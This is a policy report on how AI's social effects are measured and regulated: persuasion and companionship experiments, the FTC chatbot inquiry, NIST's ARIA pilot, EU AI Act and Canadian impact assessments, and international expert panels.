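An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a person could achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person.

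The models' strongest opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the models moved them 5.9 points further.

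Much of the models' advantage came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' pace and length, the models did no better than debaters who had returned for extra coaching. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

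A fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody yet knows whether weekly conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

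A chatbot's reputation also affects how persuasive it is. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. The model was less persuasive when a short message beforehand described it as biased against the participant's side. An experiment with an unfamiliar and apparently neutral chatbot may therefore overstate the influence of one that politicians regularly attack.

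### Counting people who turn to AI for comfort

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most of these users used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent used one designed for companionship.

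As with business adoption, estimates depend heavily on the definition. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* reports a survey by the Autonomy Institute, a think tank, in which about 80 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 had used an AI companion. Young people do use AI more, but a gap that wide probably also reflects what each survey counted. Emotional use could include both asking ChatGPT how to word an apology and talking to a simulated partner every night.

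High use of language models does not show whether they help or harm people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that 67 per cent of respondents trusted language models for health information. That trust could be good or bad, depending on the answers they receive. The paper's lead author, Florence Enock, said much more research was needed on when conversations with AI add to human relationships and when they replace them.

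The UK AI Security Institute also looked for signs of reliance. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers examined posts in an AI companion forum with more than two million users, including those written when a service broke down. Some users described anxiety, depression, poor sleep and neglected responsibilities, which they called symptoms of withdrawal. An outage has some of the advantages of an experiment, because users don't choose when it happens. But people who are upset are more likely to post than those who aren't, so the posts can't show how common the reaction is.

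Following the same users over time is of limited help in showing whether chatbots harm them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, but only 37 per cent replied to a second survey about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The study used a statistical correction for the missing replies, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who did not reply. People may also turn to a chatbot because their friendships are already failing, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did no harm.

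### Trials of warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues, whose team included AISI staff, dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 2,028 participants to different chatbots. They took one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and added a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal calculations. Adding more of it made the model warmer, so that it joked, described feelings and showed interest in the user's life. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers created five versions this way, and each participant talked to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

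After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. They still became more attached to the warm versions. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with these versions, and people who had used them were more interested in having an AI companion in future. At the end of the month, 44 per cent of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

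The warm and cold groups showed no measurable difference in emotional health at the end. The margin of error was 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any effect was probably very small. People who discussed personal matters ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. They found it in 23 per cent of participants. That number alone isn't very informative, because a quarter of people would show the pattern by chance if the two ratings were unrelated and each was as likely to rise as fall. The comparison between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who discussed personal matters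 with a warm version, one more in every 11 showed it than among those who discussed politics with a cold version.

Attachment was highest with a moderately warm model and lower with the warmest. Kirk and colleagues scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

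Everybody in the four-week trial talked to an AI, so the trial can show the effects of warmth but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. The researchers also compared the participants with 1,506 others who had only one conversation, but they did not assign people to the two groups at random. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned participants to spend three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing games that did not involve AI. On average, the two groups' social health did not differ significantly.

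The results of such trials depend heavily on what the companion is compared with. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen student helped more than texting with a chatbot, although the two people had first met briefly in person. A companion might therefore help people who would otherwise watch videos alone but leave those who would otherwise text a classmate worse off. To estimate the effect on a country, a government would need to know which case is more common.

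### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

Researchers cannot ethically assign troubled teenagers to spend hours a day with a companion chatbot, so evidence about the most vulnerable users must come from other sources. Companies hold some of this evidence, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven of them to hand over information: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

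The FTC says its commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders. They used the agency's 6(b) power, which lets it compel companies to provide data for a broad study that isn't tied to a particular legal case, according to Mondaq's *FTC Launches Inquiry into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to reply and covered advertising, safety and data handling. The commission also asked how the companies enforce age limits and use personal information from conversations.

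The FTC's most useful request for measuring social effects concerned children. Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* says that companies had to supply statistics on sensitive conversations with minors and describe, by age group, any safeguards they had tested or introduced. Surveys could not reliably collect these statistics, since few 14-year-olds would tell an interviewer that they had discussed self-harm with a chatbot. But the statistics depend on how each company detects sensitive subjects and estimates users' ages, so a company with better detection would report more sensitive conversations and look worse. The records also end when the child closes the app, so they can't show whether the conversation helped.

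By early December 2026, almost 15 months after the orders, the FTC had apparently published no findings. Its previous 6(b) study of AI, on partnerships between large technology firms and AI developers, took about a year from orders to report. When the FTC publishes its findings, it will probably combine or anonymise the companies' figures to protect trade secrets, which will make it hard to compare chatbots.

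In July 2026 the agency also asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the answers AI systems give, as PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported. In October it issued subpoenas to two developers, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas are part of a consumer protection investigation separate from the companion study, but they may still affect the study, because a company that expects the agency to investigate it has good reason to answer research questions through its lawyers.

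### NIST's ARIA programme

Through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, NIST, the US standards agency, has tried to develop a method that others could use to test both a product and its effects on users. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) says NIST set up the programme because tests of accuracy alone can't show effects on users.

ARIA tests each application in three ways. In model testing, evaluators ask it a fixed set of questions to confirm that it can do what its maker claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose, then fill in a questionnaire. Annotators read the resulting conversations, and NIST combines their judgements with the users' answers into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

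Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Testers asked about a television series without wanting to learn the ending, planned a meal around a diet, or planned a trip. NIST chose these harmless tasks to represent more serious ones. For instance, an application that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private information.

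Annotators examined 508 conversations. NIST (2025) published two sets of judgements on whether the application had broken its rules, by revealing something it should have withheld or withholding something it should have revealed. In the larger set, 185 of the 630 definite answers (29 per cent) were yes. In a smaller set that NIST describes as calibrated, 49 of 267 (18 per cent) were yes. The measured failure rate therefore depended heavily on how evaluators handled the annotators' judgements, even for television spoilers and recipes.

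The example scores show why a laboratory test isn't enough.

| Example application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each did a different task. But the three scores for a single application can differ widely. The meal planner did badly on the fixed questions and much better with ordinary users, so running only the fixed questions would have overstated its problems. The opposite was true of the television guide.

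The pilot did not measure effects on society. Field testers rated how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but nobody checked whether they did. The testers also used each application for only one task, so the pilot could not detect dependence or a gradual change of opinion.

NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations on 18 September 2026. In August, it had asked for comments on a related framework, TEVV-Athlon, which UMBC (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. Both help others run evaluations and contain no new results about users. NIST had written earlier that ARIA might eventually examine effects on the workforce if resources allowed.

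### Election answers

A voter might ask a chatbot when registration closes or where to vote. A charity or a newspaper can check such answers as well as a government can, because they don't need help from the companies that make the chatbots. The evaluator would put the same questions to several chatbots and compare the answers with the election office's information.

Testers would have to use the products that voters use, because a company can add a link to official information in its app but not in the interface it sells to software developers. They could use fresh accounts and publish every question and answer, so that a company could check any reported mistake.

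Election offices could run the test themselves. They already know the right answers, and asking a few hundred questions a week would cost very little. Companies could also notify the office when they had corrected a mistake. In a close election, though, voters might suspect officials of favouring a chatbot.

Even a precise error rate would not show how many users missed a deadline, because some would check the answer elsewhere. Researchers have to test people to measure the effect on voters. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study the UK AI Security Institute published in September 2025, conversations with AI improved people's political knowledge about as much as their own internet searches did.

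That result doesn't rule out mistakes about practical details. A chatbot can explain the parties' housing policies well and still give last year's registration deadline. A small error like this can matter more than a mistake about policy, because someone who misses the deadline may be unable to vote.

### From paid volunteers to a whole country

The participants in these experiments were paid to read and type. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the models' advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so the mix of ages or political views is unlikely to explain it. The setting is a bigger problem because few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about pensions with a chatbot, which suggests that the experiments overstate its influence. But someone who has relied on the same assistant for two years may trust it more than an unnamed partner in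 a survey.

The trial also lasted only four weeks, which is a short time to study a relationship. If it had ended after the first week, researchers would have seen that people enjoyed the warm chatbots, but they would have missed much of the growth in attachment. A one-year trial might produce different results, but more participants would drop out, and the company might withdraw the model before the trial ended.

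The results of these experiments also go out of date quickly. Hackenburg's first team finished its experiments in May 2025, and the results appeared in *Science* that December, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* Even versions of a model with the same name can differ. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3 points more persuasive than the version from the previous August, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 13 points lower. A government could keep a panel of participants and a standard set of issues ready, and repeat the experiment whenever a major model changed. This would cost little compared with a national labour survey, and the results would at least describe models that people were still using.

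Even a perfect experiment on individuals measures only the effect of a conversation, while the effect on an election also depends on how many conversations each campaign's chatbot has with voters. Suppose a campaign reaches 5 per cent of voters with a persuasive chatbot, and 1.9 points of the effect on those voters remain on election day. Average opinion across all voters moves by 0.05 × 1.9, or less than 0.1 points. If the opposing campaign uses the same model equally well, the two effects may cancel out. If only one side can afford the model, there is no opposing effect to offset the shift.

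When everybody uses the same system, its errors can also be concentrated in one place. If 10,000 voters each ask a different friend about the registration deadline and 5 per cent of the friends are wrong, about 500 people across the country get bad information. A chatbot that is wrong about 5 per cent of places could mislead the same number, but they might all live in one county. The average error is the same, but only the second case is likely to change a local result.

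Studies of companionship have a similar problem. If half the pupils in a class spend their evenings with chatbots, the other half have fewer friends to call. A trial that picks one pupil from each of 2,000 schools would miss this, because that pupil's friends would carry on as before. Researchers would need to assign whole schools, which can greatly reduce the effective sample size because pupils in the same school tend to resemble each other. The effective sample size is the number of pupils divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of pupils in each school and r is the correlation within schools. With 20 schools of 100 pupils and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so 2,000 pupils provide about as much information as 336 independent ones.

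Companies already test features on some users first, and they could make such studies cheaper by releasing features in some randomly chosen towns earlier than in others. Public researchers would need the release dates and locations, and permission to survey people in both the early and late towns, including people who had never opened the app.

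## Laws that require an assessment of effects

Most of the surveys and experiments described so far relied on people or companies agreeing to take part. A legislature can instead make an assessment a condition of selling or using a technology. Environmental law has worked this way for decades, requiring developers to report how a motorway or dam would affect its surroundings before work starts.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. It will also require public bodies and some private firms to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use certain AI systems. US state laws on layoffs, by comparison, require information from employers only after they have decided to cut jobs.

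### From a computing threshold to the regulator

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the changes that the EU adopted in July 2026. Under the Act, a model presents systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as 6 × the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) × the tokens (fragments of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

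Computing power is a rough guide to social effects. A small model inside a popular office program could affect more workers than a large one with few customers. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, based partly on how many businesses and people use it. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company may argue that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If it doesn't persuade the Commission, it must test the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking.

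The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, explains how a company can assess the systemic risks of its models. The company first writes a framework that sets limits on acceptable risk. For each new model, it identifies the systemic risks, describes how each might occur, estimates its size and compares it with the limits. If a risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must finish before releasing the model. It must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, as the law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

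The company must also monitor the model after release. It has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Other serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wave of layoffs wouldn't normally fit any of these categories, so a government will learn little about employment from incident reports.

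The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and require changes. In serious cases it can make a company restrict or withdraw the model. Under *Article 90*, the scientific panel can prompt a review by sending an alert if it suspects a concrete risk at EU level. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, fines for model developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million.

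The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the duties on model developers began in August 2025 and that the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The US executive order of June 2026 relies instead on voluntary access to models.

### How the Code shortens the list

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to people's health, safety, security and rights, and to "the society as a whole". Harm to society could include mass unemployment or a decline in children's reading, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

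In practice, the Code narrows the definition further. Companies that sign it always have to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

A company also lists other possible risks and decides which of them are systemic. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and the environment, and risks from concentration of power. The company can drop any of these if it concludes that the risk doesn't meet the definition of systemic risk.

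Of the four compulsory risks, harmful manipulation is the most relevant to public information. The Code describes it as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A developer could assess it with persuasion experiments like those of Britain's AI Security Institute. A chatbot that mistakenly gave thousands of voters the wrong registration deadline probably wouldn't count, because nobody intended to mislead them.

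The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing it doesn't guarantee that a company has met its duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July 2026 amendments, describes such codes as having limited legal effect. The AI Office could therefore object that a signatory had overlooked a wider social risk. To do so, it would need staff who understand labour markets or mental health as well as cybersecurity, and it would have to decide that the dispute was worth pursuing.

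### Jobs, inequality and education

Neither the Act nor the Code requires every developer to assess job losses, inequality or effects on education. Of these, job losses come closest to being covered, because economic security is given as an example.

Suppose a company plans to release a model that can do most of a bookkeeper's work. The company lists economic security as a possible risk, then asks whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. If cheaper models already do much of the same work, it could reasonably answer no and stop there. If it answers yes, it has to gather evidence, build scenarios and estimate the risk. The Code also says companies should consider current adoption rates when they identify risks. The assessment could produce a useful forecast of which jobs the model would affect.

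Such a forecast would still be incomplete. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so the company wouldn't have to count new jobs or cheaper services. It would also assess only its own model, whereas employers respond to all the models on sale. If five developers with equal market shares together displaced 1 per cent of office workers, each could report that its own model had displaced 0.2 per cent and call the effect minor.

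The Code's examples touch on inequality through discrimination and concentration of power, but they don't mention pay gaps. They don't mention education either, although a company could add it as a risk to society. Elsewhere, the Act treats systems that mark exams or decide admissions as high-risk. The rules for those systems protect individual students from unfair decisions, but they don't require anyone to find out whether students who use chatbots learn less.

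The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on elections, public debate and well-being every year, and to publish reports. Under the July 2026 amendments, regulators start from these assessments when an AI system is part of such a service or qualifies as one. A chatbot's legal classification can therefore determine whether its owner has to study its effect on elections.

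### A language model in a benefits office

Some organisations that use high-risk AI systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27*, the official text of this part of the Act, applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Most other private companies are exempt. For example, a supermarket chain that uses a language model to rank job applicants is using a high-risk system, but it doesn't have to carry out this assessment.

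Suppose a city's benefits office buys a product built on a language model to screen claims for housing support. The product recommends which claims to approve quickly and which to send to an investigator. The Act treats systems that evaluate eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, so once the duty applies, the office must complete an assessment that records the six things listed in Article 27 before it first uses the product.

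| Required information | What the office might write |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | The model recommends approval or a closer check, and an official decides |
| Period and frequency of use | Every working day for three years, on about 50,000 claims a year |
| People likely to be affected | Claimants and their families, including people who write the local language poorly |
| Specific risks of harm | The model mistakes language errors for signs of fraud and delays valid claims |
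| Human oversight | An official rereads each claim that the model marks as suspicious |
| Response if harm occurs | Emergency payments, a complaints desk and a person with authority to switch the system off |

The office might be able to describe these risks without knowing how large they are. Suppose all 50,000 claims are valid, 40,000 of them come from native speakers, and the model wrongly delays 5 per cent of the native speakers' claims and 12 per cent of the rest. Then 2,000 native speakers and 1,200 others wait longer for their rent money. Article 27 doesn't require the office to estimate such error rates in advance or measure them later, although the office must update the assessment if the recorded information changes.

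The assessment is therefore a prediction, not an impact evaluation. To evaluate the model's impact, the office could send a random sample of claims to officials who can't see the model's recommendation, then compare delays and mistakes in those claims with those in the rest.

After the assessment, the office sends a completed questionnaire to its market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether products comply with the law. Bodies that enforce equality and other rights can request the documents from that regulator. The office must also register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment that the public can read. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a closed section and leave out the summary. A claimant can complain to the regulator and ask the office to explain the system's role in a decision.

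The office would have more duties if it built the screening tool itself from a general-purpose chatbot. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, it could become the system's provider under the law, which would make it responsible for technical documentation and risk management.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. For products already on the market by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before that. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, this grace period also covers later copies of the same product. An authority could apparently buy an older product in 2028 and not assess it for another two years. The grace period could end much sooner if replacing the language model inside a product counts as a significant design change, since suppliers may do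 this several times a year.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has more experience of this kind of assessment, though only within government. Since 2020, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using an automated system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people.

The assessment is an online questionnaire in which officials answer about 100 questions on the system's design and data, and on how its decisions could affect people's rights, health and economic interests. Their answers produce a score, which places the system on one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person has to make the final decision.

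Other questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, including consultation and work on data quality. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for these measures, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. With this deduction, a system that scores 55 per cent of the maximum would fall to about 47 per cent and move from the third level to the second. The department would then no longer need a person to make the final decision, which is one of the main safeguards.

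The Canadian method has some advantages over the European one, because it links the result to specific requirements and departments have to publish it. The immigration department, for example, has published an assessment of a tool that sorts visa applications. But officials score their own projects, and many government tools have no published assessment. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 automated tools that the federal government had used or tried, when the government's website had fewer than 20 assessments. Some of the tools didn't need an assessment because they made no decisions about people, but the size of the gap suggests that the website doesn't give a full picture of government AI.

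### Cost, box-ticking and secrecy

Businesses and public bodies object to the cost of assessments, and EU legislators partly agreed in 2026. In the July amendments, they acknowledged that the burden of complying with the Act was heavier than expected, and attributed this to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

The cost per claim depends heavily on how many claims an office handles. If an assessment takes 100 hours of staff time at €60 an hour, it costs €6,000. That is 12 cents per claim for an office with 50,000 claims a year, but €20 per claim for a small town with 300. The Act lets a town rely on an earlier assessment from a similar case, and since July the town can also reuse parts of the data protection assessment it may already have to carry out. Both kinds of reuse are sensible, provided the town checks whether its claimants resemble those in the original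 assessment.

A more serious problem is that organisations may treat the assessment as a formality. An organisation that has already paid for a system has a reason to describe its risks as manageable. Article 27 doesn't require a regulator to approve the assessment, or the organisation to abandon the system if the risks turn out to be large. Similarly, developers that follow the Code choose their own limits for acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge them.

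Supporters reply that officials who have to write down who could be harmed will notice problems while they can still fix them. Amsterdam's experience gives this argument some support. The city developed an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation, and early tests showed that it wrongly flagged immigrants more often than others. The team adjusted the training data, but in a 2023 trial on real applications, the algorithm wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, so the city abandoned it. However, the algorithm wasn't a language model, the AI Act wasn't yet law, and Article 27 doesn't require the kind of trial that led the city to abandon the algorithm.

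There is little systematic evidence on whether compulsory assessments prevent harm. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) describes a study in which the EU's rights agency interviewed AI developers, vendors and users about areas such as employment, education and public benefits. Interviews can reveal practical difficulties, but not whether an assessment reduces wrongful refusals. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares policies in the EU and seven countries, but it scores the policies' provisions and doesn't estimate their results.

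The delay gives the EU a chance to collect better evidence. A national government could select some benefits offices at random, require them to complete the assessment in 2027, and let the others wait until the legal deadline. Comparing wrongful delays and successful appeals in the two groups would show whether the assessment changed anything for claimants.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from the assessments of models. The Act treats the documents that developers send to the AI Office as confidential. Under the Code, companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive details.

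This is reasonable for a report on how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The case is weaker for reports on mental health or economic security. A forecast of which bookkeeping jobs a model could replace may be commercially sensitive, but it isn't dangerous, and those workers have an interest in seeing it. As with companies' usage figures, the AI Office could publish combined totals. Otherwise, labour ministries and statistical agencies in EU member states may have to estimate these effects without evidence that the Commission already holds.

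## International panels that pool the evidence

Officials in most labour ministries can't repeat the Stanford payroll study, and few have time to read the hundreds of other papers on AI and work. International panels do some of this reading for them. Their members collect published studies, judge how far to trust each one and describe what the studies support together, but make no measurements of their own. Two panels now do this for AI, one that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit and one that belongs to the United Nations.

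### From a mandate to a published report

Governments at the 2023 summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government (2024) published the first version in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text.

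More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts of each section. The writers then sent a combined draft to a group of senior researchers, to companies and charities, and to an advisory panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed it. The governments' nominees could give technical feedback but could not veto any of the text. Bengio and colleagues list China among the nominating countries, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

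The report came out on 3 February 2026 and uses evidence published before December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). An asterisk marks references that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the writers limited the new one to risks that arise from the most capable systems. A government interested in data centres' water use therefore needs another source.

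### Jobs and autonomy in the safety report

Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers. National studies from Denmark and the United States support the finding on overall employment. Narrower studies found larger changes. On one freelancing website, writing jobs fell by 2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent. In Britain, firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. The British result resembles the American payroll data and is open to the same rival explanations.

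The economists whose work Bengio and colleagues review disagree mainly about the future. Some expect new jobs to offset the losses, as in earlier waves of automation. Others think wages and employment could fall sharply if AI becomes cheaper than people at nearly every task. The outcome depends on how capable AI becomes and whether it creates new work that people still do better than AI. Bengio and colleagues give no probability for either outcome. They use four scenarios for AI's capabilities up to 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress and come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

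The evidence on human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to set their own goals and act on them, is thinner. Researchers don't agree on how to define or measure autonomy when people use AI. One of the better studies is an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

Bengio and colleagues report that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of using it. The underlying study examined colonoscopies in Poland. Before the doctors had AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After they began using it, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4 per cent. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, so the panel's wording makes the effect sound much smaller than it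 was. Because the study compared results before and after AI was introduced, a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Officials should check a synthesis's figures against the original studies before acting on them.

Some of the mental health figures come from OpenAI, which estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about 490,000 people. Some of them may already have been ill when they turned to ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure how many people it harmed. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and noted that systematic studies were lacking.

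### The UN panel and the American objection

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a panel of 40 experts and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The panel must assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI every year and present its findings to the forum, but it may not prescribe policy.

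More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The UN cannot change their findings.

The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN not to try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic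 competition. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The panel has no power to regulate, so the American objection is more persuasive as a worry about what the panel might lead to. Governments that accept a shared set of findings may find it easier to agree on shared rules. But countries can reject a rule without rejecting the research behind it, and two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's objection. In practice, the objection may limit the panel's access to data, since a US government that opposes the panel is unlikely to encourage American companies to help it.

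Ukraine's representative made a narrower complaint, that the expert Russia nominated had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China wanted the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own AI capacity.

### What the first UN report found

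The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report represents the members' broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point.

The panel found that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about employment. It contrasted a relative decline in employment of roughly 15 per cent among young American workers in exposed occupations with Danish data showing almost no effect, and took this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the comparison is a poor test because the American figure covers only young workers, while the Danish study covered all ages. As with the Stanford and Yale results, the two may differ because the researchers asked different questions, rather than because Denmark has different labour laws.

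The panel's economic forecasts vary widely. In the lowest estimates, AI adds less than 1 per cent to total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) over ten years. Intermediate estimates put GDP 5 to 7 per cent higher after the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and workers' share of income drops from about 60 per cent towards zero.

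The panel also cites a large survey of economists and other forecasters. Most of the variation in their answers remained when they were asked to assume the same pace of AI progress, so they disagreed more about how the economy would respond than about how good AI would become. The median forecast for the United States was 1.2 per cent a year by 2030. The main text describes this as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth as a whole. If the footnote is right, AI would add only a few tenths of a percentage point, because American total factor productivity has grown by nearly 1 per cent a year in recent decades without much help from AI.

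The evidence on education is more definite. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than those without AI, and those with a version that gave hints and guided them through each step did 127 per cent better. The ordinary chatbot's users underperformed in a later assessment, while the guided version reduced this harm. A ministry that measured only practice scores would have concluded that both versions helped.

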